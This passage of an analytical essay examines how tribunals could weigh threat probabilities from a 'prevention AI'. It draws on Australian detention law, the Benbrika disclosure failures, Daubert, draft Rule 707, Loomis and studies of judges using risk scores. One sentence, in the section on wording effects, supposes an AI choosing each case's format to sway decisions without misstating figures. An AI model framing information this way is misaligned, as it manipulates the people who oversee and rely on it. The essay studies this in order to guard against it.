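Donaldson's review, published in March 2023, recommended abolishing continuing detention orders. He doubted that anyone could make valid predictions from so few cases, and wrote of Australia's laws of this kind, "I doubt that anyone knows whether they have made us safer." According to the INSLM's *Statement* on the Benbrika case, he also proposed that, for as long as the system lasted, the government should have to search more widely for unfavorable material, disclose expert reports that cast doubt on its evidence, and file affidavits about the steps it had taken.

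The government formally responded more than three years later, on 12 August 2026, and introduced a bill the same day. In their announcement, *Bolstering Australia’s Counter-Terrorism Laws*, ministers Rowland and Burke (2026) said the bill would extend the powers for three years and keep them "effective, proportionate and responsive to evolving threats". The bill came eight months after a terrorist attack killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration in Bondi.

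The bill left continuing detention in place. According to Wallace (2026), in the opposition speech *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, the main change was to supervision after release. Control orders, which impose conditions on people in the community, would become the usual method. A court could make an extended supervision order only if the government had sought detention and failed to meet the test for it.

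On 20 November 2026, Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws* reported that a counter-terrorism bill had passed. It was presumably this bill, since the existing powers were due to expire on 7 December. Former judge Alan Robertson was appointed in July 2024 to investigate the non-disclosure, but according to Theodora, nothing had emerged from his inquiry by that November.

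### The American test for expert evidence

US courts have accepted much weaker predictions than VERA-2R's. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas jury had to decide whether a convicted murderer would be dangerous in the future before it could sentence him to death. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him testified that he would be. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The Court still allowed the testimony, reasoning that psychiatrists were not always wrong and that cross-examination and opposing experts would expose the weak predictions.

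That reasoning applies poorly to a prevention AI, because nobody can cross-examine the AI in the usual sense and its arguments may be more persuasive than the opposing expert's.

Ten years later, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Court told federal judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested asking:

- whether anyone has tested the method
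- whether other experts have reviewed it
- what its known or potential error rate is
- whether standards control its use
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

A method doesn't have to satisfy all of these factors. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony probably meets each of three conditions: it will help the court or jury, it rests on sufficient facts, and it comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably.

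A single error rate is not much use for judging a probability. The honest AI's 20% forecasts are exactly right, yet most of the projects halted because of them would have caused no harm. A judge applying *Daubert* to threat probabilities should ask how often harm followed each stated figure and how many cases that rate is based on.

Rule 702 was written for human witnesses. If a party submits a machine's output on its own, there may be no expert to question. To address this, a federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. Under that draft, a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if the evidence met the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. The draft exempted the outputs of simple scientific instruments.

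One objection was that the draft might encourage parties to do without experts. A redraft from May 2026 would normally require an expert, and would require notice to the other side. For a threat probability, notice would give the opponent time to find out how the AI has performed, and the opponent could ask the expert to explain any pattern of errors, such as forecasts that were consistently too high. Neither draft is in force. The Supreme Court must send new federal rules to Congress by 1 May of the year in which they take effect, so unless Congress legislates, Rule 707 cannot apply before December 2027.

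Even then it would not cover many of the hearings where a prevention AI would appear. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to bail decisions, sentencing, or applications for search and arrest warrants. Judges deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which can halt an activity until trial, often consider evidence that would be inadmissible at trial. A federal judge can also issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The rules generally apply in a civil trial over a permanent halt, but a laboratory might already have been closed for a year by then.

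A judge can still ask the *Daubert* questions when the rules don't require them. Courts can also impose conditions, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that a sentencing judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose developer kept its formula secret. The court allowed such scores but said judges could not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison. It also required each score to come with a written warning that the formula is secret, that the tool relies on group data and that it has no validation study for Wisconsin.

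### How judges respond to risk scores

Whether a warning like Wisconsin's helps depends on how judges use scores, and the evidence on that is mixed. Judges in the randomised pretrial trial mentioned earlier usually followed the recommendations, but they might have made the same decisions without them.

Larger studies of real cases have found that risk scores have modest effects. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Bail practice changed noticeably at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac later studied risk scores in Virginia sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges responded to the scores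 but often departed from them, for example by being lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending.

These studies compare periods or groups of cases that might differ in other ways, so they provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. They still suggest that judges do not automatically follow a number on a form, at least when no arguments accompany it.

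When judges depart from a score, they usually don't improve on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have done, using differences between judges to estimate outcomes that couldn't be observed. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An adjudicator that wants discretion to override scores should therefore record its own overrides too.

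The same score can also push judges in opposite directions. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges a hypothetical case. They varied whether the defendant was poor or relatively affluent and whether the file contained a risk assessment:

| Defendant | Judges choosing prison or jail, without the assessment | With the assessment |
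|---|---|---|
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Both defendants received the same assessment. It may have led judges to see a poor defendant's background as a sign of danger instead of a reason for sympathy. Because the case was hypothetical, the shifts may be larger or smaller in real courtrooms.

The wording of a risk estimate also affects decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When the patient's risk appeared as a percentage, 21% refused, compared with 41% when the same risk appeared as a number of patients out of every hundred. An AI that chose its wording case by case could use this effect to sway decisions without misstating any probability, so the adjudicator should require the same format in every case.

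There is little direct evidence on whether judges give a tool less weight after seeing a poor record. Experiments with the general public give some reason to doubt that they do. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but that this effect could change once they had seen the model perform. In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), people making mock bail and loan decisions could not judge how accurate the algorithm was, and did not rely on it more when it was more accurate.

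In the Benbrika case, the critical study first influenced the government, which gave up on detention partly because of it, according to Woods and Giannini. One case can't show how judges in general would respond. It would be safer to decide in advance how courts should treat a forecast with a given track record than to give a judge an accuracy figure and hope it has the right effect.

### Three levels of reliance

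No court has published such rules for a prevention AI, so the scheme below is inferred from the cases and methods above.

| Weight | What the adjudicator could require | What the figure could support |
|---|---|---|
| None | The forecast lacks a defined harm or deadline, the AI has no scored record for this kind of harm, or the applicant has withheld a critical evaluation | Nothing; the adjudicator decides on the other evidence |
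| Some | Registered forecasts, an independent audit, and a better score than a simple checklist on the same kind of case | An inspection, a short halt with an early review, or added support for other evidence |
| Decisive | All of that, plus a measured harm rate clearly above the threshold and a second assessment of the same file that agrees | A full halt that the other evidence would not justify alone |

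A tribunal that gives an AI's probability no weight can still consider what the AI found. If the AI sends a photograph of a broken containment seal, an inspector can go and look at the seal. The photograph doesn't depend on the AI's track record, although its interpretation might.

A figure has decisive weight when the adjudicator would refuse the order without it. The closer the risk is to the threshold, the larger the record needed to justify that weight. Suppose the tribunal wants the whole 95% range for the harm rate to lie above 15%. If the AI's estimate of 20% is correct, the tribunal needs about 250 comparable projects that ran without a halt, about 50 of which caused harm. The hypothetical year without halts provides only 100. If the tribunal then begins halting projects and refuses ten requests a year at random, collecting 250 projects from those refusals alone would take 25 years.

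If an AI's 60% predictions are accurate, ten unrestricted projects could be enough to show that the true rate of harm is above the threshold. Six harms in ten cases are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and that whole range is above the threshold. The tribunal could therefore give decisive weight to the AI's high figures while treating its figures of 16% or 20% as one consideration among several. It could not do this for the AI that overstates risk, because only about two in ten of the projects that AI rated at 60% would cause harm.

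If decisive weight depended on a measured harm rate, predictions of the rarest catastrophes could also never receive it, because no record of such events could be long enough. An AI that warned of an engineered pandemic would have to persuade the tribunal with evidence that people can check. The tribunal might still grant a brief halt on weak evidence because the possible harm is so great, but it should then give that as its reason, not the AI's accuracy.

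The requirements should be stricter for more severe orders. A two-week pause costs a laboratory some money, and the tribunal can end it after an inspection, but someone detained for three years cannot get the time back. An adjudicator could reasonably decide that an AI's figure should never be decisive for detention, much as Wisconsin's court ruled for COMPAS.

### What the affected person must be able to see

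These levels work only if someone has a reason to point out when a record falls short, and the person facing the order has the strongest reason. To do so, that person or their lawyer would need at least:

- the registered forecast, including its base rate and any earlier figures for the same case
- the AI's results in similar cases, with the void cases and missing outcomes counted
- every evaluation of the AI that the applicant holds, whether favorable or not
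- the facts about them that the AI relied on

Loomis could check the information that went into his score but not how COMPAS weighed it. With a large AI model, even the developer may be unable to explain the weighing. Letting the person's expert correct a fact and rerun the same version of the AI would partly make up for this. If the AI had wrongly attributed another laboratory's accident to the one in the case, and correcting this lowered the threat probability from 20% to 3%, the tribunal could see, without knowing how the model works, that the error had produced most of the estimate.

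Some evidence, such as an informant's name, will be too sensitive to show the person. A lawyer with security clearance could examine it on their behalf, but without being able to discuss the details with the client, the lawyer will miss errors that only the client would notice. Keeping the AI's overall record secret is much harder to justify. The department sent Donaldson the Corner and Taylor study with a note that it contained "operationally sensitive material", but much of the study reviewed published research.

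A duty to disclose isn't enough if the applicant decides what it covers. In 2025 the government was back in court with Benbrika over another post-sentence order. 11 St James' *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2) [2025] VSC 223* (2025), a summary from the chambers of a barrister who acted for the police and intelligence chiefs, describes two more documents that the defence received late, one immediately before the trial and the other during it. Both were central to the risk assessments and undermined the government's psychiatric expert. Two reviewers had been assigned to decide what to disclose, but there was no third review when they disagreed, so in practice a single lawyer decided.

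A prevention AI's record could avoid this problem because it doesn't have to pass through the applicant. The registry's custodian could send the same file to both sides as soon as the AI applies for an order. Auditors could be required to give the custodian every report when they finish it, including reports that the developer or the government paid for and didn't like.
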